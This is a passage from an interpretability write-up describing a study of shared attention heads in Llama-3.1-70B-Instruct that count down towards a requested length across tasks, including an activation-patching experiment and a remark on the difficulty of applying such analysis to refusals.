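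A mechanism found on one task may also be too specialised to explain much else. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide some evidence that a counting mechanism can be more general. They found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a requested sentence length remains. The heads align a curve for position with a curve for target length, as Haiku's boundary heads do. They also help to predict the ends of random strings and tweets, and to format tables.

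In one experiment, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two strings of equal length and let it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two with states from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end near the shorter length. The mechanism works across tasks and in two model families, but all the tasks involve counting towards a limit. To explain a refusal in the same way, researchers would first have to work out what quantity the geometry represents.
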